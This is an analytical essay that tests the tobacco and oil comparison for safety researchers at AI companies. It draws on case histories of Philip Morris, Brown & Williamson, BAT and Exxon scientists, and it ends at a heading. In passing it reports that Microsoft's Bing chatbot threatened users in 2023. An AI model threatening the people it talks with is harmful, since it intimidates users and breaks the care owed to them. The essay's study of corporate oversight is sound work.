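# AI companies founded on safety and the limits of the tobacco and oil comparison

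## The tobacco and oil comparison and three claimed differences

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also employ people to make those systems less dangerous. Observers often liken these employees to the scientists and reformers who worked inside tobacco and oil firms in the twentieth century. In this comparison, a firm earns its money from a harmful product and hires scientists and reformers, many of them sincere and some very good. Judges, journalists and legislators trust the firm a little more because those people work there, but the product and the business hardly change.

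If AI safety jobs follow the same pattern, people who take them help their employer more than the public. Defenders of such jobs answer that AI companies differ from tobacco and oil companies in three ways: their founders set them up with safety in mind and they hire people for their commitment to it, the worst harms from AI lie in the future, and legislators are still writing the law. These claims are largely true, but their implications are much less clear. Each difference could give a worried employee more power over the company, but could also make it harder to notice that the company is using the employee.

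DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic matter most to the argument. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google has owned it since 2014. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and Hassabis has suggested that developers might do best to pause as they approach it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, spoke openly about the damage human-level AI could do. It later released ChatGPT. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year. Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that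 without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Anthropic sells the Claude models, mostly to businesses, and has built its brand around safety.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

The most detailed version of the comparison concerns university money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla 2021, first circulated in 2020) compares the history of the large technology companies with that of the cigarette makers. In 1954, facing new studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco firms ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health officials. The firms then paid for research through a body later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the Council had funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers with more than $130 million in grants.

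Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the money.

To measure technology companies' reach into universities, Abdalla and Abdalla checked which computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had won grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google and OpenAI. They then widened the count to "any financial tie", which included doctoral fellowships and past employment.

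| Group | Tie to a large technology company | Share of those with known funding | Share of everyone in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | Direct funding | 52% (77 of 149) | 29% |
| All computer science professors | Any financial tie | 84% (125 of 148) | 47% |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | Direct funding | 58% (19 of 33) | 39% |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | Any financial tie | 97% (32 of 33) | 65% |

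As the last column shows, the websites disclosed too little to classify over two-fifths of the professors, and the well-known percentages leave those people out. If none of them had a tie, the 84 per cent would fall to 47. Later writers have tended to drop this qualification. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, repeats the 97 per cent as though it described all the ethics faculty. "Any financial tie" is also a loose category, since it includes old internships.

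The study's larger limitation for the question of safety jobs is that Abdalla and Abdalla studied professors, who draw their salaries from universities. They discuss employees once, citing leaked Google documents that told the company's own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Their figures measure how widely the companies fund outsiders, not what a safety researcher on the payroll can get done. Nor do they claim that the companies mean to distort research. Lawsuits forced the tobacco firms to hand over files that revealed their intentions, and no comparable files exist for the technology firms. The tobacco comparison is also partly meant to provoke. Abdalla and Abdalla explain that academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them, and that mentioning cigarettes made them think harder.

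Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use tobacco and oil to criticize what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry casts doubt on a risk and then says that nobody should act until the doubt has gone. They print three unattributed quotations and invite the reader to guess the subject. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The quotations sound alike, but similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, and a demand for evidence can be reasonable when the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues partly concede this when they warn against treating everyone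 who makes the demand as one camp.

Hiscott applies the same history to the AI companies' own safety research, but notes that tobacco executives denied the danger, whereas some leading figures in AI talk about it constantly. She offers the cynical explanation that executives who stress the danger present themselves as the only people able to handle it, and so gain influence over their own oversight. Scott Alexander later rejected that whole line of thought in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

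Alexander himself had drawn the oil comparison in 2022, for a different audience. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety works this way. The essay mostly explains why people who fear AI don't treat AI companies as environmentalists treat Exxon, a question his readers kept asking. He argued that the companies' safety teams do good work, with good funding and access to the latest models, and that a hostile campaign would throw this away and do the most harm to the companies that can be shamed.

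Amodei has made the comparison too. In an interview that CBS's *60 Minutes* aired in November 2025, he warned that AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew about dangers and did not talk about them. He went further in September 2026, when he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the technology's risks. Critics liken Anthropic to a tobacco firm, while its chief executive uses tobacco as the example of what the company exists to avoid. His comparison is about companies staying silent on risks. Anthropic does rather well by that standard, but a company can talk freely about a danger and still increase it.

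### Leverage, co-optation and cover

An *insider* is an employee who joins or stays in a company partly to make its product less harmful. People who argue about insiders tend to conflate several things that can happen to these employees.

*Leverage* is an insider's power to get the company to do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. *Cover*, also called safety-washing, is the credibility a company gains from employing safety staff, whatever they achieve. The list of universities that the Mississippi jurors saw was purely cover, because it helped the defendants regardless of the quality of the science.

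*Co-optation* means absorbing critics into an organisation in a way that stops them threatening it, whether or not anyone intends this. The sociologist Philip Selznick established the term in social science with his 1949 study *TVA and the Grass Roots*, about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. He used it for the way a threatened organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making in order to survive. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a public role but little power, from informal co-optation, in which a powerful outside interest gets a real but unpublicised share in decisions.

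The TVA practised both formal and informal co-optation. Formally, it emphasised the participation of local citizens' groups, which decided little. Informally, it left much of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby, who bent the agency towards their own interests and away from some of its original aims. People who accuse safety staff of being co-opted nearly always mean the formal kind, a seat without power. Selznick's case leaves open an outcome that insiders hope for, in which the company takes in its critics to protect itself and then has to make concessions to them.

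Scholars have kept arguing over the case. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), *TVA and the Grass Roots* led others to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle with one another. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early history, stresses the political conflicts of the New Deal and what it calls "ruthless domination". This is a useful corrective because critics sometimes lose without being absorbed.

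An employee can have real influence over a company and also provide cover for it. They might win a real concession on one product and thereby make the company look trustworthy enough to release the next three. An insider's achievements are therefore not enough to establish whether the company was using that person.

### Mission and recruitment

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are *mission-founded* companies, meaning that their founders gave reducing a harm as a reason for starting them. Cigarettes were an *inherited product*, meaning that they were already the tobacco firms' main source of income when their harm became known. A tobacco employee who said that cigarettes killed people was attacking the business, whereas Anthropic's chief executive agrees with employees who say that AI might kill people.

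On the hopeful reading, this gives insiders leverage. They can quote the founders' promises back to them. The company also badly needs skilled researchers, who are scarce, and many of them joined for the mission (Anthropic in particular recruits people for their concern about AI). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin partly credits this for the success of pressure on AI companies. He says many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

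The same facts can also be read suspiciously. A company that shares its critics' vocabulary has less to fear from criticism, and if it hires the people most worried about AI, it employs those most likely to have organised against it from outside. This can happen without anyone planning it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" while neglecting the harm that today's chatbots do.

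A founding mission also lets managers answer objections by saying that if they did not build the technology, someone worse would. Alexander argued in 2022 that someone would build superintelligence sooner or later, and that the companies that cared more about safety happened to be in the lead. If shame or resignations slowed them, companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got there in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Amodei made a version of the argument in September 2026, when he opposed a ban on superintelligence partly because other countries, "including authoritarian countries", would build it.

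The argument may be correct, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. Alexander acknowledged that his dates were made up and that the true ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty extra years of safety research could be worth more than a careful builder. The argument also depends on the careful company still being careful when the time comes, and on its presence not speeding up its competitors. Alexander himself gave a reason to doubt the last condition, since he thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. Each new careful company can speed up the race, which the next one then cites as its reason to enter.

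The argument that a safety-focused company should build AI because others would build it less carefully is hard for an insider to challenge, because it can accommodate many objections. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought makes it more important that the right people build it. A company that has weakened a promise can still be defended as better than its worst rival. A cigarette maker could also have said that competitors would sell cigarettes if it stopped, but that would have been an excuse for continuing, whereas for a company founded on safety it is the reason the company exists. An employee who thinks of resigning can reason the same way by imagining a less scrupulous successor. The argument can be disputed only when the company says under what conditions it would stop.

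### Harm that has not happened yet

Smoking had already killed people when the tobacco firms hired their scientists. The catastrophes that worry AI safety staff are *prospective harms*, meaning predicted harms that have not happened. AI already does harm, through fraud and cyberattacks for example, but the case for most of the safety jobs at issue rests on the risk of these much larger harms.

This can strengthen insiders' position, because outsiders have no hospital records to consult. The people who test an unreleased model know things about it that no regulator or journalist does, and their judgement is a good part of the evidence. They also seldom have to persuade their managers that a danger exists. In September 2026, according to The Irish Times, employees of several AI companies pressed top executives for a pause. Those executives had already said in print that the technology could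 do severe harm.

But when the harm lies in the future, the company can also put off the costly response. Hassabis's pause would come near superintelligence, and somebody at DeepMind would have to recognise when that point had come. When CBS News asked Amodei whether his call to slow down meant that Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said no, and that every generation needed proper testing. That may be the right policy, but an insider who accepts it also accepts that the decisive test of the company comes later, and may go on accepting this for years.

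Good safety work is also hard to tell from useless safety work before a disaster happens. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes had helped engineers discount the warnings. A company with a good safety team can have the same record as a company whose team exists for show until something goes wrong. Amodei conceded a version of this when CBS News asked him about the charge of "safety theater", saying that some of Anthropic's claims "can be verified now" and others will depend on the future.

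The companies may also discourage the people whose judgement matters most from speaking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, claims that current employees say less in public about the risk of extinction than former ones because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He uses this to rebut the idea that the warnings are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would be unlikely to silence its own staff. That is a fair point, but employees who give their warnings only inside the company are close to being co-opted.

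### Unfinished law

Governments regulate tobacco heavily, and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires participating governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. They regulate AI far less. When CBS News interviewed Amodei in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test commercial AI systems for safety. Rogelberg (2025) counted 38 states with AI measures of some kind.

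Where the law says little about AI, a company's own rules govern much of its conduct, and the employees who draft them make decisions that a regulator would otherwise make. Legislators looking for a model may copy those rules, so an insider who gets a good rule adopted at one company might see it bind all AI companies a few years later. Few chemists at a cigarette maker in 1970 had a similar chance to shape the law.

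The company can use the same opening. Its lobbyists benefit from the reputation its safety staff have earned, and legislators who would turn away a tobacco executive ask an AI company for advice. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, which says it wants regulation, quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. He says the bill would also make it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous training run. Lawyers would have to judge whether he reads the draft correctly, but his example shows how an employee could spend years making a company credible on safety and have no say in what it asks Congress for.

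### Three questions for judging a case

To tell whether a company's safety work gives it leverage or serves as cover, it is more useful to ask three questions about particular decisions than to look at the company's intentions or the quality of its research. Good intentions are consistent with both, and the Council for Tobacco Research funded plenty of good science.

*Did a decision change at a cost to the firm?* Headcounts and publications don't show whether this happened. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025, which shows what it spends but not what it has given up. A delayed release or a refused contract would count, provided that the company would not have done the same without the insiders. That condition is hard to apply to a company whose customers like its reputation for caution, because some safety measures pay for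 themselves.

*Could management reverse the commitment alone?* Google created an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and disbanded it after a scandal over one proposed member. Several technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 with civil society groups as members. One of those groups, Access Now, later left because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes. A promise that executives can withdraw at will may still be worth having, but it lasts only as long as they want it to, and a statute or a binding contract is harder to undo.

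*Could an outsider check it?* The public learned what the tobacco firms had known only decades later, when courts made them hand over their documents. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to its models, similar to the access its own employees have. That would make outside checking easier, but the promise is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

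The three answers may differ, and verification is the biggest problem for insiders. An employee who privately talks a company out of a dangerous release has had real influence, but outsiders can't confirm it. An employee who has achieved nothing can hint at similar successes, and the company benefits from such hints whether or not they are true.

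## Tobacco: scientists hired to make cigarettes safer

Cigarette makers also hired scientists who wanted to reduce harm, sometimes for that purpose. The claim that only AI companies do so is therefore false, though a narrower version may be true. Court files and internal papers record what the companies asked several of these scientists to do, who stopped the work, and what came of it years later.

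### The 1953 meeting and the companies' laboratories

On 14 December 1953 the heads of almost every large American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* names Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, as the organiser. Two new studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War* the executives feared for the industry's existence. They turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. Ten days later its staff wrote in a memo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), that anything the companies did at this stage should aim at "reassurance of the public". The staff suggested research into why mice in smoke-filled chambers did not get lung cancer, and into which illnesses people had wrongly blamed on tobacco.

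The executives then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran on a first-year budget of $1.2 million. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its grants to universities helped shield the companies from criticism, but it had no power over what they sold.

Scientists in the companies' own laboratories worked on the product, and few of them doubted that it was dangerous. When researchers from British American Tobacco (BAT) toured American and Canadian firms in 1958, they reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. *Reengineering the Cigarette* (Schwartz, 1999) quotes their report and describes several attempts to act on that belief, including two proposals that did not go far. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at BAT's American subsidiary Brown & Williamson, proposed admitting the health risks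 and selling a much better filter that still delivered "a nice jolt of nicotine". A year later Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, urged his company to make cigarettes that could pass biological tests on all the major health questions.

Government scientists also hoped to make cigarettes safer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join the group planning a less hazardous cigarette because its officials assumed that the manufacturers wanted safer products and knew how to make them. A chemist who joined a tobacco company in the 1970s to reduce the harm of smoking was following a respectable theory.

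### Green at British American Tobacco

S. J. Green ran BAT's research and sat on its board. PBS describes him as a lifelong advocate of safer cigarettes, so his case tests whether seniority was enough to bring them about. In 1976 he wrote an essay on smoking and causation. Glantz (2026), in *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality*, recommends it to anyone puzzled by present-day companies that insist the evidence against them is not "causal". Green complained that legal considerations dominated the industry's public position on whether smoking causes disease.

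Sir Charles Ellis, another of BAT's leading researchers, held patents on a virtually smoke-free cigarette called Ariel, which the company never marketed. SourceWatch's *Reasons for not making a safer cigarette* reproduces a confidential reply to a scientist who had suggested that BAT try to develop a safer cigarette. The writer warned that anyone who tried was "in danger of being interpreted as accepting that the current product is 'unsafe'". Green eventually broke with the industry over health and gave internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a researcher who studied the tobacco companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*. Green seems to have had about as much formal standing as a scientist can have in a company, but that did not get the product changed.

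### Farone and DeNoble at Philip Morris

William Farone joined Philip Morris in 1976, having earlier spent eight years testing the safety of consumer products at Lever Brothers. Philip Morris asked him to look for business outside tobacco and to make cigarettes less toxic. California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case* reports his testimony that the second task took about 80 per cent of his time. Within a year he was director of applied research, with 150 people under him. He tried cobalt in filters to reduce carbon monoxide, and bred bacteria to eat nitrosamines, which he considered the most dangerous group of carcinogens in smoke.

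Farone gradually noticed that a laser system that saved money by punching ventilation holes in cigarette paper went into use quickly, while technologies that would have made smoking safer dragged on for years. He had to ask Thomas Osdene, a director of research, to find out whether a change reduced cancer in animals. Osdene arranged the tests at a company-owned laboratory in Germany and usually gave him the results only by word of mouth. Farone once asked to keep the sheet Osdene was reading from, and Osdene replied that he had to destroy it.

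In late 1983 Farone's boss told him he would soon run the whole research department. Six months later the company withdrew the offer. Farone suspected it was punishing him because his wife, who also worked there, had complained of sex discrimination, and he threatened a complaint of his own. Philip Morris fired him within a week, citing "irreconcilable differences" and insubordination. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence that the company punished him for safety research, though its lawyers had been restricting what he could do. Dan Webb, a lawyer for Philip Morris, called Farone a bitter former employee with a motive to distort the evidence.

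Victor DeNoble's experience was more clear-cut. Philip Morris hired him in April 1980 to set up a laboratory that would look for a substitute for nicotine that rewarded the brain in the same way without harming the heart. In his sworn statement for a later federal case, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he explained that he accepted because "a tobacco company" was asking him to "do something to make the product safer". His team tested several hundred compounds and found one, 2'-methylnicotine, that met the criteria.

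To test the substitutes, DeNoble needed a reliable measure of how rewarding nicotine was. His team put a tube into a vein of each rat and gave the rats two levers, one of which delivered a dose of nicotine. The rats learned to press that lever and kept pressing it. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body, so the effect had to come from the brain. DeNoble cautioned that nicotine was a weaker reward for rats than cocaine, and that self-administration is typical of drugs that people abuse but does not prove addiction on its own.

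The company's response to DeNoble's results depended on how useful they were to it. It encouraged him to publish one study, which found that rats showed no change in behaviour when nicotine was withdrawn and so suggested that nicotine was not addictive. It was also enthusiastic about his finding that acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, strengthened the effect of nicotine. By his account, after he presented this to executives in January 1982, they discussed using the best ratio of the two in a product for South America. DeNoble had been hired to make smoking safer, but this finding showed the company how it might make cigarettes harder to give up. He did not know whether it ever changed a cigarette because of his work.

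DeNoble has described in detail how the work ended. When he presented the lever experiments in New York, Ross Millhiser, a top executive, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In early 1983 lawyers arrived and spent about six months copying the laboratory's files. The journal *Psychopharmacology* had accepted DeNoble's paper on self-administration, but managers told him to withdraw it. That November the company's president, Shep Pollack, visited the laboratory with Fred Newman, a senior company lawyer. Pollack asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addictive, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer.

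On 5 April 1984 a manager praised DeNoble's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. When he went back the following week to open a safe, the cages and the data were gone. Farone, testifying in Quebec in 2013, described a 1984 meeting at which staff learned that research on nicotine and addiction would end immediately. According to *Day 125 William Anthony Farone* (2013), a report of that day's hearing, he said Newman had explained that smokers had sued the year before and that the company wanted to eliminate information in case there were more lawsuits. Both witnesses had lost their jobs at Philip Morris and testified against the industry, so their accounts call for some caution. But they separately gave litigation as the reason for ending the research, and this matches a 1983 memo, quoted by Schwartz, in which the company's lawyers called nicotine research "ill-advised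 from a litigation point of view".

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no expiry date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. When he and a colleague presented some of the research anyway in 1986, a company lawyer threatened action, and DeNoble withdrew the self-administration paper from the journal for a second time. It was still unpublished when he gave evidence nearly two decades later.

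### Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist who had worked for health-care companies, joined Brown & Williamson in 1989 as vice-president for research and development. He said the company had recruited him to work on a safer cigarette, then abandoned the project and had a lawyer rewrite the minutes of a meeting where scientists had discussed it. He also objected to the company adding coumarin, a flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals, to pipe tobacco. Brown & Williamson fired him in 1993 and disputed his account of why.

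Wigand signed a stricter confidentiality agreement to keep the company's health insurance, which he needed for his sick child. He spoke anyway, first to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and then, in November 1995, under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. CBS at first held the interview back because it feared Brown & Williamson would sue over the agreement, then broadcast it in February 1996 after the testimony leaked. The company sued Wigand and circulated a long dossier attacking his character. It dropped the suit in 1997 as part of a proposed national settlement.

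He had a similar title to Green's and lasted four years. This suggests that a shortage of senior people who believed in the work was not the main obstacle.

### Why a safer cigarette was a legal danger

Under American product liability law, a smoker could sue a manufacturer over a defective product without proving negligence. The companies defended themselves with two arguments that were hard to reconcile. They said that nobody had shown that smoking caused disease, but also that smokers knew and accepted the risks, because cigarette packets had carried warnings under a 1965 law. According to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, one BAT lawyer called this a "tightrope policy", since American companies could not say that smoking was either bad or good for people.

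Work on a safer cigarette threatened this defence at every stage. Chemists first had to identify which substances in smoke caused disease, which meant accepting that some did. Their tests produced documents that a smoker's lawyer could demand. To sell the new cigarette on its merits, the company would have to tell customers that the old one, which brought in nearly all of its money, was more dangerous. A jury could ask why the company had not made the change years earlier, and why it still sold the old cigarette. Wakeham, whose 1964 plan had failed, recalled that his legal department's view was "that you couldn't be criticized for not knowing something".

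The policy reached well beyond the United States. In 1981 Don Hoel, a lawyer for the industry, reportedly told the board of INFOTAB, the industry's international association, that members had to keep to the American legal position even in countries where nobody was suing them. Some members wanted to urge people to smoke in moderation, but this implied that heavy smoking was harmful. In 1980 someone at BAT proposed in an internal memo that the company admit the link between smoking and disease, arguing that its position on causation had put its integrity "seriously in question", as the Los Angeles Times' *BAT Exec Urged Firm to Admit Smoking-Disease Link* reported. Usborne, in *BAT memo 'discussed revealing health risks'*, writes that fear of lawsuits apparently stopped the proposal.

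Lawyers therefore acquired powers that research directors usually hold. They reviewed manuscripts, advised on which experiments to stop and helped choose the outside scientists the industry funded. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, a 1995 analysis of Brown & Williamson's internal papers, found that the lawyers had steered scientists away from particular lines of research, and noted that this made little sense if the company believed its own denials.

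Lawyers were one reason that smokers never got a much safer cigarette, and weak demand and opposition from anti-smoking groups were others. Philip Morris spent $300 million on Next, a brand with almost no nicotine, but customers did not want it. When R. J. Reynolds test-marketed Premier, an early low-smoke cigarette, anti-smoking groups asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate it as a drug delivery device, and Reynolds withdrew it. Philip Morris used that episode to argue that its opponents would attack any safer product. The argument was self-serving but had some basis, since a company that expects lawsuits if it admits harm and a hostile campaign if it reduces harm has little reason to do either.

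Low-tar brands were the supposedly safer cigarettes that did sell in large numbers, making up nearly two-thirds of American sales by 1999. Most of the benefit was illusory, because smokers inhaled more deeply or puffed more often to get their nicotine, and some covered the ventilation holes with their fingers without noticing. Lynn Kozlowski, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Schwartz that smokers took the word "light" to mean safe. The apparent safety of these brands served as cover, because many people who might have quit could switch to them instead.

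### What Judge Kessler found

The federal government sued the industry in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in a 1,653-page opinion. She found that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine, suppressed research and destroyed documents. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her paragraph on the lawyers, which says that at every stage they had "played an absolutely central role". She had sanctioned Philip Morris in 2004 because eleven of its senior people had failed to preserve evidence for the case.

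However, she accepted only part of the government's argument about safer cigarettes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she held that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. People who retell Farone's and DeNoble's stories often leave this out. There is very strong evidence that companies stopped research that might have hurt them in court, but weaker evidence that they withheld a safer cigarette that smokers would have bought, because that claim depends on what customers would have done.

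The penalties were modest. An appeals court had already ruled that Kessler could not make the companies give up past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections and stop using words such as "light". Further appeals narrowed and delayed the order, and the first corrections ran in American newspapers and on television in late 2017.

### Derek Yach and the money from Philip Morris International

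By the 2010s a tobacco company could say openly that smoking kills. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States and separated from its American parent in 2008, had begun to promote heated tobacco as a replacement for cigarettes. It no longer had to hide people who wanted to reduce harm, and could pay them to speak publicly about that goal.

Derek Yach was the most prominent of them. He had led the World Health Organization's tobacco programme and helped create its tobacco treaty. In 2017 he launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years. Yach did not work for the company, but his position resembled an insider's because he took its money in the belief that it would help him reduce harm faster.

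The foundation's defence had some substance. The foundation said that its rules kept the company out of its research decisions and that it would publish whatever it found. Yach argued that about a billion people still smoked, that existing policies were too slow for many of them, and that most of the damage came from burning tobacco, not from nicotine. Few other donors were spending much on the problem. In the 1990s, Farone had similarly argued that regulators and companies should cooperate on less dangerous ways to deliver nicotine.

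Within weeks, the World Health Organization said that Philip Morris International had a clear conflict of interest and that governments and health bodies should not work with the foundation. Early in 2018, the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would refuse its money. Critics pointed out that the company was still selling hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year and resisting taxes and advertising bans, and that it was now associated with Yach, an architect of the treaty under which governments are meant to keep the industry at a distance. The company later reduced its contribution. Yach left in 2021, and the foundation has since changed its name and said that it no longer accepts tobacco money.

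Yach's independence protected only the research. He had no say in how many cigarettes the company made or what it lobbied for, so the company could keep every promise to him and carry on as before. It gained respectability as soon as he accepted, while any influence he had over it depended on results that might take years. This is a stronger objection than the source of the money, which drew much of the criticism but does not make a study wrong.

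### What the insiders achieved, and when

None of the four scientists got his company to replace its main product while he worked there. Their influence came later, through other institutions. In December 1993 an FDA investigator who was cold-calling former Philip Morris employees reached Farone. The agency gave him the code name "Philip", and he spent months teaching its staff how cigarettes work. Mitch Zeller, who ran the inquiry, called these lessons "Cigarettes 101". In April 1994 Farone watched seven chief executives swear to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and decided to go public. DeNoble testified before the same committee two weeks later.

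These disclosures added more to knowledge of the companies than to medical knowledge. The US Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988, while DeNoble's main paper remained unpublished. But DeNoble and Farone could show that Philip Morris's scientists had accepted that nicotine was addictive while its executives denied it, which mattered a great deal to a jury deciding whether the company had lied.

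Company documents made it hard to dismiss the testimony as the grudges of fired employees. An anonymous sender had mailed Brown & Williamson papers to Glantz in 1994, and Green's papers helped to document the British side. Court cases then forced the release of far more. By 1998 the public could read six million industry documents, more than 35 million pages, according to the WHO. That year 46 states settled their claims for $206 billion. The Supreme Court blocked the FDA's first attempt to regulate cigarettes in 2000, and Congress gave the agency that power in 2009.

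These disclosures required a harm that people could already measure. States sued to recover money they had spent on treating sick smokers, so they could show judges their hospital bills and decades of studies tying the illnesses to cigarettes. Their claims gave judges a reason to order the companies to open their files. DeNoble's former employer could enforce his silence for a decade, but not against Congress or a court. Smokers went on dying during the years when the best-informed witnesses were barred from speaking.

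### What remains of the recruitment difference

Tobacco companies recruited DeNoble and Farone to reduce harm, and Wigand said he was recruited for the same reason, so hiring such people is weak evidence of what an employer will let them do. It is also not enough for managers to privately share their concern. Farone said he never heard anyone at Philip Morris deny that smoking caused cancer or that nicotine was addictive. The disagreement was over whether the company could afford to act on that knowledge.

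The remaining difference is that leaders of AI companies state the danger publicly and use it to recruit. A tobacco scientist broke company policy by repeating at a conference what everyone in the laboratory believed, while an AI researcher can quote the chief executive. Safety researchers at AI companies also come from the same small pool of people who build the models, so their departure hurts the company more than it would have hurt a tobacco company. DeNoble worked with three or four people in a laboratory that his managers could close in an afternoon without delaying cigarette production.

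A company's open admission of the risk should make it easier for AI staff to raise the subject and find allies. But it also removes the gap between what the company says and what it knows, which eventually gave the tobacco scientists their power. A company that has always admitted the risk can't be caught denying it. Its employees would have to show that it had broken a specific promise or ignored a specific result, and they would need access to the records while the decision could still be changed. Founding a company on a health mission doesn't guarantee that it will protect health either, as Juul later showed with nicotine vaping.

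## Exxon: climate research before the harm was visible, 1977–1989

Smokers had already died by the time tobacco scientists studied the harm from cigarettes. When Exxon's researchers began studying climate change in the late 1970s, the serious damage was still a forecast and no government limited carbon dioxide. These two conditions are among those that are supposed to set AI apart.

Much of the evidence comes from Inside Climate News, a non-profit newsroom whose reporters spent eight months reviewing company papers and interviewing former staff. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints their 2015 series in full. A Columbia University team separately researched the company's archives and reported similar conclusions in the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*.

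### The 1977 briefing and the tanker

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon Research and Engineering, told the company's Management Committee that the most likely way people were changing the climate was by burning fossil fuels. The committee was made up of the chairman, the president and the senior vice-presidents, and a colleague of Black's recalled that it considered only matters affecting the whole corporation. A year later Black told a wider group of managers and scientists that, according to outside estimates, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 3°C. He thought the world had five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

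Outsiders already knew most of this. The US National Academy of Sciences had warned in 1977 that if governments waited until they felt the effects of warming, it would be too late to prevent them. Henry Shaw, who led Exxon's early work on carbon dioxide, heard the Academy's conclusions that October at a meeting in Atlanta. He also learned that the new Energy Department planned to spend about $9 million on research in the field.

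One of the largest unknowns was how quickly the oceans absorb carbon dioxide. If they took up the gas quickly, the oil industry would have longer to adapt. In August 1979 Exxon fitted its supertanker *Esso Atlantic* with instruments to sample the air and seawater between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The company budgeted more than $1 million over three years and recruited two Columbia scientists, Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi. Takahashi said they insisted on publishing their results whatever they found, and Exxon agreed, whereas Philip Morris never gave Victor DeNoble that freedom.

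### What managers said the research was for

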